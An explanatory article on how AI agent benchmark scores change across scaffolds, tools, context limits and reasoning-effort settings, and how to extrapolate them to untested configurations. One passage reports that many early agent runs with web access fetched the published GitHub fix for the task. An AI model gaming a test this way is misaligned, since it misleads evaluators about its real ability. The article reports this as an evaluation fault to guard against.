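# Extrapolating AI capability test results to untested agent scaffolds and tool combinations

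## What is extrapolated, and from what

An AI agent is a language model running inside other software, called a scaffold, which sends the model instructions, carries out the actions that the model's text requests, and determines when the work is over. Developers and government institutes measure what an agent can do by giving it a benchmark, a set of tasks with checkable results, and reporting its pass rate, the share of tasks it completes. That rate applies to one model in one scaffold, with particular tools and resource limits. People who later use the same model will put it into other scaffolds and give it other tools. Extrapolating a capability test means estimating how the model would do in those arrangements from its scores in the tested ones.

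### One agent, one task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, works. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README. Before the request reaches the model, the scaffold builds a prompt around it. The prompt contains general instructions, which vary by model, and a list of the available tools with descriptions. It also states which folders the agent may write to, when the agent must ask for permission and which folder it is working in. The user's request comes last.

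The model's first output contains some reasoning and a request to run one command, `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the request and the file's text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool request, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. The scaffold then returns control to the user.

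Some of the scaffold's work is less visible. A long job can take hundreds of cycles, and each one lengthens the prompt. A model's context window limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can process at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case. If a model writes a tool request with a stray comma, a strict scaffold records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request and carries on, so the same output can lead to failure or success depending on the scaffold.

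Scaffolds vary widely in how much they do. LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* documentation describes one with 100 lines of Python that gives the model only a command line. At the other extreme, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) studied agents that fetch data from an unreliable source, using a scaffold that followed fixed rules to retry failed requests, remove duplicate records, page through the results and submit the answer. A rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for agents built on Kimi and Claude. The gap was small partly because the scorer graded the form of an answer and never compared its values with the truth. Still, on one of the tasks, a small model and one ten times its size got the same scores, run for run.

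So the score belongs to the whole arrangement, and it helps to have fixed words for the parts:

- The *model* is the trained language model at a stated reasoning-effort setting, the dial by which some developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. By this definition OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort and o4-mini at high effort are two models.
- The *scaffold* is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, manages its context and decides when to stop. Many authors say "harness" instead, and *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent.
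- A *tool* is a function the agent can call, such as a browser, a code interpreter or a search engine.
- The *limits* cap the tokens, time and computing resources of a run. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents train other language models, each agent gets 10 hours on one H100 GPU, a processor for AI work.
- A *configuration* is one model, one scaffold, one set of tools and one set of limits.

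Many authors count tools as part of the scaffold, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) does. For prediction, it is useful to treat them separately, because a user can often switch a tool on or off without changing anything else.

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the configuration failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. A single scaffold rarely shows everything a model can do. In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds ran the same model, GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, while 184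 were solved by at least one of the five.

One response is to hold the scaffold fixed. Zhu and colleagues argue for a standard scaffold and compare it to a wind tunnel, which does not try to reproduce real flight but lets engineers measure the contribution of one wing. A fixed scaffold works well for ranking models, but it gives no estimate of what a model will do in somebody else's scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on a popular coding test by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. Regulators want the broader estimate. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, calls for tests that match both the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and the scaffolds and tools of expected use, but a developer cannot know in advance every scaffold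 that a customer or an attacker will build.

### Why nobody tests everything

Suppose an evaluator has 5 models, 5 scaffolds, 8 optional tools and 3 token budgets. Each tool is either on or off, so the tools alone allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 sets. The number of configurations is

5 × 5 × 256 × 3 = 19,200.

A ninth optional tool would double it to 38,400.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, each of one agent on one task, across 9 models and 9 benchmarks. One pass through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and one pass through the most expensive cost more than $450. At those rates, which reflect September 2025 prices, running each of the 19,200 configurations once would cost about $250,000 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $8.6 million on the most expensive. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation,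 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. When they searched earlier work, they found that four or more of their models had been run in the same scaffold on only 2 of their 9 benchmarks.

The count of 19,200 is also low because it treats each scaffold as fixed, when strictly speaking every edit to a scaffold's instructions makes a new configuration. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that changed one instruction, a short encouragement to stop and report difficulties. Mean scores rose on two benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles and mazes, but changed only slightly, and in no consistent direction, on a third that tests command-line work.

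### Four kinds of untested configuration

Some of the gaps are much easier to fill than others. They fall into four kinds, from the easiest to the hardest.

An *in-between setting* lies between two tested settings, with everything else the same. If an agent has scores at budgets of 100,000 and 1 million tokens, its score at 300,000 is an in-between setting. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, ran o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort but not at medium. Drawing a straight line between the two scores to estimate the missing one is still an assumption. In 21 of their 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort brought equal or lower accuracy, so accuracy may well rise and then fall as effort increases, and the medium score could be higher than both the low and high scores.

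A *new pairing* combines a model and a scaffold that evaluators have tested in other combinations but never together, so nobody has observed how well the two work together. For example, Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 in BrowserUse, a scaffold that automates a web browser, and ran GPT-5 and several other models in SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, but they never ran Opus 4.1 in SeeAct. The tasks also differ in this example, because SeeAct ran only on Online Mind2Web. In the simplest form of the problem, the tasks stay the same.

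A *new tool combination* is a set of tools that no one has tested together, although each tool has been tested in some other set. For example, Codex can give its model a command line, a planning tool and web search. An evaluator might have scores for the command line with the planning tool and for the command line with web search, and want the score for all three. Tools can duplicate each other, so that adding the second helps little. They can also depend on each other, as when a search tool that finds a dataset is more useful to an agent that can run code on it. There are also more combinations of tools than pairings, with 256 sets and 25 pairs in the example above.

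A *new component* is a scaffold or tool that has never been in any test. Codex accepts tools from MCP servers, outside programs that supply tools through a common protocol, and Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools during a conversation. An agent can therefore acquire an untested tool in the middle of a job. Past scores don't reflect that tool's effect, so an estimate has to rest on the new component's resemblance to older ones. Whether the resemblance is close enough depends on the prediction method's *applicability domain*, chemists' term for the range of inputs within which a method's stated accuracy holds.

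Strictly, interpolation means estimating a value between known values, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Predicting results for an in-between setting is interpolation, and predicting them for a new component is extrapolation. New pairings and new tool combinations fit neither term neatly, because each part is within the tested range but the whole is not. In the loose sense, "extrapolation" covers all four cases.

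### Main effects and interactions

How predictable a new pairing is depends on how independently the parts of a configuration act. A small table with invented pass rates shows how a prediction can fail.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 54% |

Suppose first that nobody has run Model B in Scaffold 2. Model A gained 10 points from the move to Scaffold 2, so the natural guess is that Model B will also gain 10 points, going from 60% to 70%. Its actual score in Scaffold 2 is 54%, 6 points lower than before the move.

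With all four results, the evaluator can separate main effects from interaction. The *main effect* of a component is the average change in performance from switching to it, taken across the components it is paired with. Moving to Scaffold 2 raises Model A's score by 10 points and lowers Model B's by 6, an average change of +2. Replacing Model A with Model B adds 20 points in Scaffold 1 and 4 in Scaffold 2, an average of +12. The mean of all four scores is 51%. From the main effects alone, Model B in Scaffold 2 would score above that mean by half of each effect, or 51 + 6 + 1 = 58%. It scored 54%. The 4-point shortfall is the *interaction*, the part of a configuration's performance that the main effects of its components do not explain.

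An *additive model* predicts a score by summing the main effects, assuming there are no interactions. The guess of 70% was an additive prediction from three results, and it missed by 16 points, four times the size of the interaction. The miss was this large because each of the three known scores also differs by 4 points from what its main effects predict, and all three differences push the estimate upwards. An interaction that looks modest in a complete table can therefore cause a much larger error when one of the cells is empty.

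Hiding the 54% from the predictive model until it has made its prediction, and then comparing the two, is a *held-out test*. Some of the miss may come from *rerun noise* rather than interaction. Rerun noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same configuration on the same tasks, and it can be large. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with one model on a test of 198 multiple-choice questions and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It saw about as much variation with a single setup.

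Some test results show interactions between models and scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues report that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Interactions can occur even when the average effect of scaffolds is small. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the choice among three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variance in results, yet one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

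### Log-odds

Adding percentage points has a flaw that shows up near the ends of the scale. If a scaffold lifts one model from 40% to 60%, the additive prediction for a model already at 90% is 110%. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding on a different scale. The odds of success are the pass rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

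where p is the pass rate. A pass rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A rate of 40% has odds of 0.67 and log-odds of about −0.4, and a rate of 90% has odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2.

If a scaffold adds 0.8 to the log-odds, it multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The model at 40% goes from −0.4 to 0.4, a pass rate of about 60%, and the model at 90% goes from 2.2 to 3.0, a pass rate of about 95%. The same gain in log-odds raises the weaker model's pass rate by about 20 points and the stronger model's by about 5, and no gain can push a prediction above 100%. A pass rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, which is a problem when an evaluator has run only a few tasks.

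The choice of scale also affects what counts as an interaction. Gains of 20 points for one model and 5 for another are a strong interaction in percentages, but can be equal in log-odds. The choice matters little in the invented table because its pass rates lie near the middle of the range, where the two scales nearly agree. An additive prediction for Model B in Scaffold 2 is 69% in log-odds and 70% in percentages, and Model B scored 54%. Switching between scales like these cannot remove an interaction in which a scaffold helps one model and harms another.

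## How far scores move when only the scaffold changes

Several research groups have compared the same model's scores on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. The differences range from under one to about 80 percentage points. Most of the differences on coding tasks are near the low end. The large differences usually have a specific cause that an evaluator can often find in the logs, such as a scaffold that ran out of room for its history or discarded something the model needed.

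### Small differences

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR makes most of these measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop, much like the one in OpenAI's Codex. At each step, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several propose actions, and several more compare the proposals, then carries out only the top-rated action. Critics doubted that either scaffold could match Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. So in February 2026 METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5.

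Neither Claude Code nor Codex did detectably better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR bootstrapped the results, resampling them at random many times and recalculating the answer each time to see how much it depends on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

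A result like this could also come from a badly installed product, so METR read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the older scaffolds. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. Opus 4.5 might also have needed more than its 8 million tokens in Claude Code, since its results had not clearly levelled off by that point. A second measurement with 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon. The products could still have a moderate advantage. METR describes its versions of them as rough around the edges, and it tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex. It doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, which leaves room for a sizeable gain.

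Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two other models once on each of 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's 8-point gap is a difference of four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

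Token use differed much more than pass rates did. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The two scaffolds had level pass rates under a 15-minute time limit with no token cap, but that result might not extrapolate to a test with one. OpenCode averaged more than 500,000 tokens per attempt, so a cap of 300,000 would probably cut many of its runs short without affecting Goose's.

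The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop without a solution, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong one or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Some of these differences reflect the settings, since OpenCode had no limit on turns. Even so, how a scaffold fails may carry over between models more reliably than its score does.

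### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

A gap of a few points between scaffolds means little unless we know how much scores vary when the same run is repeated. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured both. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with the same setup. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted another 445.

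A task flips when it passes in one run and fails in another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, changing the scaffold flipped 7 to 8% of outcomes, and rerunning the same scaffold flipped 6 to 8%. On the 45 hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both scaffold changes and reruns, compared with 26% for a change of model. Most flips cancel out. If 36 of 445 tasks flip, 20 in one direction and 16 in the other, the pass rate moves by less than a point.

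Changing the scaffold also had little effect on which files the agents edited. Liu and Han compared the files edited in two runs of the same task, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Two runs in the same scaffold scored 0.80, two runs of one model in different scaffolds scored 0.79, and runs of two different models scored 0.74. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, but their pass rates on the larger task set differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models.

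Rerun noise is easy to mistake for a scaffold effect. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

The number of tasks determines how small a difference a comparison can detect. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would be significant four times in five. By that standard, Vats and Golev's 8-point gap could be noise, and their study could also have missed a real gap of that size.

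Two of the differences Liu and Han found are harder to attribute to noise. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points. This lead is the largest of 21 comparisons on those tasks, so its size is probably exaggerated. Still, OpenCode came last with one model and first with the other, an interaction that a prediction would miss if it simply added separate model and scaffold effects.

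### Large differences

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much bigger gaps. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered his predictions before collecting data. Five models answered 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, three times each, in three scaffolds. One was ReAct, and another had the model write a plan and then carry it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that reviewed progress.

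At the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The effect of the scaffold differed between models (interaction test, p < 0.0001). Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That held at the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. It did not hold at the harder level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively.

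The 28-point gap excludes the many runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service, most of them in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap halves to 14 points. Excluding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others.

ReAct had a full web browser, while the two planning scaffolds both had the same search tool and text editor, so the tools may also explain part of the gap. For Opus, the two planning scaffolds improved on ReAct by almost the same amount, 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% at the harder level in the scaffold that plans first and 75% in planner-actor-rater, although the confidence intervals overlap. Tools are less likely to explain this difference because both scaffolds had the same ones.

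The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team found a larger gap on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The team had published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, and the team's own run gave 78%. Correcting grading errors raised the score to 95%, but those 17 points were not due to the scaffold.

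Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points. Adding another model's change to Opus 4.5's CORE-Agent score of 42% would therefore have given very different predictions for Claude Code, depending on the model chosen. Sonnet 4.5's 18-point gain gives 60%, while the loss for Opus 4.1, the closer relative by name, gives about 32%. Opus 4.5 actually scored 78%.

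The largest gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score compares an agent's action count with a human baseline, so it is not a pass rate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

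| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the two harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter harness, where every score is close to 100%. An evaluator with results from only one harness would badly misjudge the effect of effort in the other.

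Many news reports added to the confusion by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, argues that the official scaffold lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the scaffold, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra suggest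 the same effect. Neither source reports a run with only one of the two changes, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

Noise cannot account for the 36-point difference on CORE-Bench, which is nearly three times the difference Liu and Han could detect half the time on a set of about the same size. The 11% and 15% shifts Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified are harder to judge, because each is a maximum with no rerun to compare it with.

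### Runs that fill the context window

When a long task fills the context window, some scaffolds, such as Codex, shorten the history, while others stop. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this difference in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* by building a scaffold whose parts they could switch on and off. They ran four open models with no context management, so a run ended when the window was full, and then with four methods of removing or summarising old material. The table shows how many percentage points context management added to the pass rate, averaged over the models and the four methods.

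| Context window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32k | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64k | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96k | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128k | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Context management raises scores less as the context window grows, because fewer runs overflow it. On SWE-bench Verified, 78.7% of runs without context management overflowed a 32k-token window, and 8.7% overflowed a 128k-token window. No runs overflowed with any of the four management methods. The same scaffold change therefore adds 36 points with the smaller window and 3 with the larger one, and many score reports leave out the window size.

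The gain also depended on the model. At 32k, the largest Nemotron-3 model rose from 6.4% to between 51% and 58%, and the smallest rose from 9.4% to between 21% and 24%. Both had been failing for lack of room, and with more room the larger model could solve many more of the tasks. Adding the small model's gain to the large model's original score would have missed most of the large model's improvement.

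Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same pattern with a different scaffold. She compared two configurations on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3.6. The first kept the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent kept repeating a failed command. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration solved 72 tasks and the first solved 43, a difference of 17.2 percentage points. At 43,008 tokens, the second solved 87 and the first 76. At 262,144 tokens, they were nearly equal, at 101 and 102. Lewis ran each configuration once at each window size and tested the three sizes at different times, so the exact gains are uncertain. The second configuration also improved the results of three other models at the smallest window, but the gain varied by model (31,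 22 and 9 tasks).

Some runs that overflow the context window would have failed anyway. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management. The model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other two scaffolds.

The harm on ARC-AGI-3 came from what the model could no longer see, so overflow alone does not explain that result either. The official scaffold dropped old messages and kept the game going, so counting the runs that ended at the limit would not have revealed the problem. The loss may have been unusually harmful because the games reveal their rules only through play. A coding agent can reopen a file that is dropped from its history, but a model playing a game has to redo its lost reasoning.

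### Models trained with a particular scaffold

The CORE-Bench team suggested that the Claude 4.5 models might do well in Claude Code because Anthropic had tuned them for it. If training makes a model work better in its maker's scaffold than in others, scores from a neutral scaffold will understate how well it works in the maker's product, and scores from that product will overstate its performance elsewhere.

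In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 tasks, each in its maker's scaffold and in a neutral one, deepagents. Most of the tasks came from private code, and the rest came from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither maker's scaffold had a clear advantage on average, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of several points in either direction.

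The average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results that nearly cancel when weighted by number of tasks. Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 tasks from private code and led by 23.7 points on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for others to test, and there were only 19 contest tasks. But if the pattern is real, a scaffold effect measured on one mix of tasks may not apply to another, even for the same model.

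Other results also count against the idea that models generally do better in their own developer's scaffold. METR found no such advantage for Claude Code or Codex. Liu and Han ran the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hard tasks, and it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A DeepSeek model did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the three outside scaffolds.

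Training can still tie a model to particular features of a scaffold. Fan and colleagues gave their agents either a set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, or a command line for almost everything. With only the command line, the smallest Nemotron-3 model kept calling file tools it had learned in training but no longer had. Such calls ended 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench, where its pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, its pass rate fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, but the largest Nemotron-3 model scored 3.6 points higher with only the command line. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case from Thangarajah and colleagues, in which models given extra training on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

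This also fits the results on ARC-AGI-3, since OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning still visible to them. Scores may depend on whether a scaffold supplies the features that a model learned to use, which a scaffold from another company can do. The CORE-Bench results remain unexplained. The team also suggested that the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent had helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones, but the published scores do not settle which explanation is right.

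### Faulty connections

Some apparent scaffold effects come from the software that connects a scaffold to the benchmark or model. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal benchmark adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point difference is larger than most reported differences between scaffolds.

The interface through which a scaffold reaches the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models return empty answers or cut answers off early. It also cites model developer MiniMax's claim that one of its models scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through MiniMax's own interface than through the generic one that many scaffolds use. Evaluators who change the scaffold often unintentionally change the interface too.

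OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. When a response reached the maximum length, or cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of OpenCode's runs, 34 ended with a response cut off at the cap, and 33 of those failed. If all 33 had succeeded, the pass rate would have risen by 7.4 points, slightly less than the deficit. Liu and Han then raised the cap on 73 tasks where it had ended at least one run. Over two runs of each task, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which was not statistically significant. Averaged over the two runs, the 13 extra passes would add about 1.5 points on the full set of 445 tasks, so the cap may explain only part of the deficit.

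Faults can also raise a score. Liu and Han found that 71% of their early DeepSeek and Qwen runs with web access had fetched the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. If one scaffold had blocked the web and another had allowed it, the difference in scores would have looked like a very large scaffold effect.

Whether to correct a fault depends on what the estimate is for. If a customer will run OpenCode with the same cap, the estimate should count the tasks lost to that cap as failures. A scoring script that rejects answers with an extra line break exists only in the test, so the evaluator should fix it before comparing scores.

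### Signs of a large effect

Before evaluators have any results from a new scaffold, the most useful warning sign is the share of runs that ended at a limit in the tested one. In Fan and colleagues' results, context management raised scores by between about one-sixth and one-half of the share of runs that had overflowed. On SWE-bench Verified at 32k, for example, 78.7% of runs overflowed and the gain was 35.7 points. If 3% of an agent's runs overflow, a scaffold that manages context better is unlikely to add more than a point or two by that route, but if 40% do, the tested score is a poor guide to the new one. When the new scaffold has the tighter limit, evaluators can roughly estimate the effect by counting how many successful runs used more tokens than the new limit allows.

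Calls to tools that do not exist, or in a format the scaffold cannot read, suggest that the model learned a different interface. So does a scaffold that drops the model's reasoning between steps when the model's maker recommends keeping it. Dropping the reasoning seems riskiest on tasks where the agent learns as it goes and cannot look things up again.

A scaffold's age may also matter. When the CORE-Bench team built its benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%. By late 2025, the team was running far stronger models in a scaffold whose instructions had suited weaker ones. A change in the direction of the scaffold effect between related models, such as the one between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, is a strong warning sign. Detecting this requires results from at least two models in both scaffolds.

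A scaffold's complexity is a poor guide to its score. Claude Code is far more elaborate than mini-SWE-agent, but their average scores were almost equal. A scaffold from the model's own maker has no consistent advantage. Changing the scaffold can also have a large effect on a strong model's score, as it did for Opus 4.7 on GAIA and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

When a capable model does ordinary coding tasks with plenty of context and no sign of faults, it is reasonable to expect scores to differ by up to about 5 points between scaffolds. Liu and Han could rule out a larger difference in eight of their twelve comparisons on the larger task set. They also ran one model on 400 spreadsheet tasks and found differences of no more than 2 points. Outside such work, there is less evidence and the gaps have been larger. Large gaps can also appear without warning signs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode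 led by 14 points on the hard tasks, and nobody has explained why. On the 445 other tasks, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

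## Deciding what the estimate must support

Before estimating a score, an evaluator has to decide what someone will conclude from it. The same test results can be strong evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another, and the claim also determines which further tests are worth paying for. Four kinds of claim are common:

- A *model claim* is that model A beats model B and would still beat it in other scaffolds. A company choosing a model to build several products on needs this kind.
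- A *system claim* is that one complete system, a particular model in a particular scaffold, beats another. This is enough for a customer choosing between two finished products.
- A *score claim* is that an untested configuration will score a given value, such as 60% give or take 5 points.
- An *upper-limit claim* is that no realistic configuration of a model exceeds a given level. A developer relies on one when arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous in anybody's hands.

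The invented table from the first section shows how much these can differ. Model A scored 40% in Scaffold 1 and 50% in Scaffold 2, while Model B scored 60% in Scaffold 1 and 54% in Scaffold 2. If each score comes from 1,000 tasks, the system claim that Model B in Scaffold 1 beats Model A in Scaffold 2 is secure, because the 10-point gap exceeds the sampling error of about 4 points either way.

The model claim is much weaker. Model B leads by 20 points in one scaffold and by 4 in the other, so its lead depends heavily on the scaffold. If a third scaffold cut the lead by another 16 points, Model B would trail by 12. Running another 10,000 tasks in the first two scaffolds would make those two estimates more precise, but it wouldn't show whether Model B leads in a third.

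The table shows only that Model B can reach at least 60%, so it cannot support a claim about the model's upper limit. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 78% when it ran in Claude Code. Anyone who had taken the first score as proof that the model could not exceed 50% would have been wrong by 28 points.

A claim also needs to specify the tasks and scaffolds it covers, so that a later test could refute it. "Model B is better than Model A" is too vague to check. A testable version is "Model B solves more tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified than Model A does, on average over the open-source coding scaffolds available in October 2026."

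### Generalizability theory

Examiners have long faced a similar problem, because a student's mark depends on the questions and the marker as well as on the student. Classical test theory treats a mark as a true score plus a single random error term. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, divides that error by source.

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the theory with an invented investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. People write essays in response to prompts, and raters mark the essays. The prompts and the raters are *facets*, sets of similar conditions under which a measurement could take place. Smith decides what belongs in each set. She might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another investigator might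 want high-school teachers and so would have little use for her results. A person's *universe score* is the average mark they would get over all the prompts and raters that Smith accepts.

Each mark is the sum of an overall average, three main effects (the person's ability, the prompt's difficulty and the rater's leniency), their interactions and a remainder. Smith has several people answer several prompts, has several raters mark every answer, and estimates how much each part varies:

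| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Persons | 0.25 |
| Prompts | 0.06 |
| Raters | 0.02 |
| Person–prompt interaction | 0.15 |
| Person–rater interaction | 0.04 |
| Prompt–rater interaction | 0.00 |
| Remainder | 0.12 |

The person–prompt interaction is large, so the writers' ranking changes a good deal from one prompt to the next. It changes less from one rater to the next.

With these variances, Smith can predict the reliability of a test she has not yet run. Averaging over more prompts shrinks every error that involves prompts, and the same goes for raters. For a test with three prompts and two raters, she divides the person–prompt variance by 3, the person–rater variance by 2 and the remainder by 6. The error in the ranking is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, and the reliability of the ranking is

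0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

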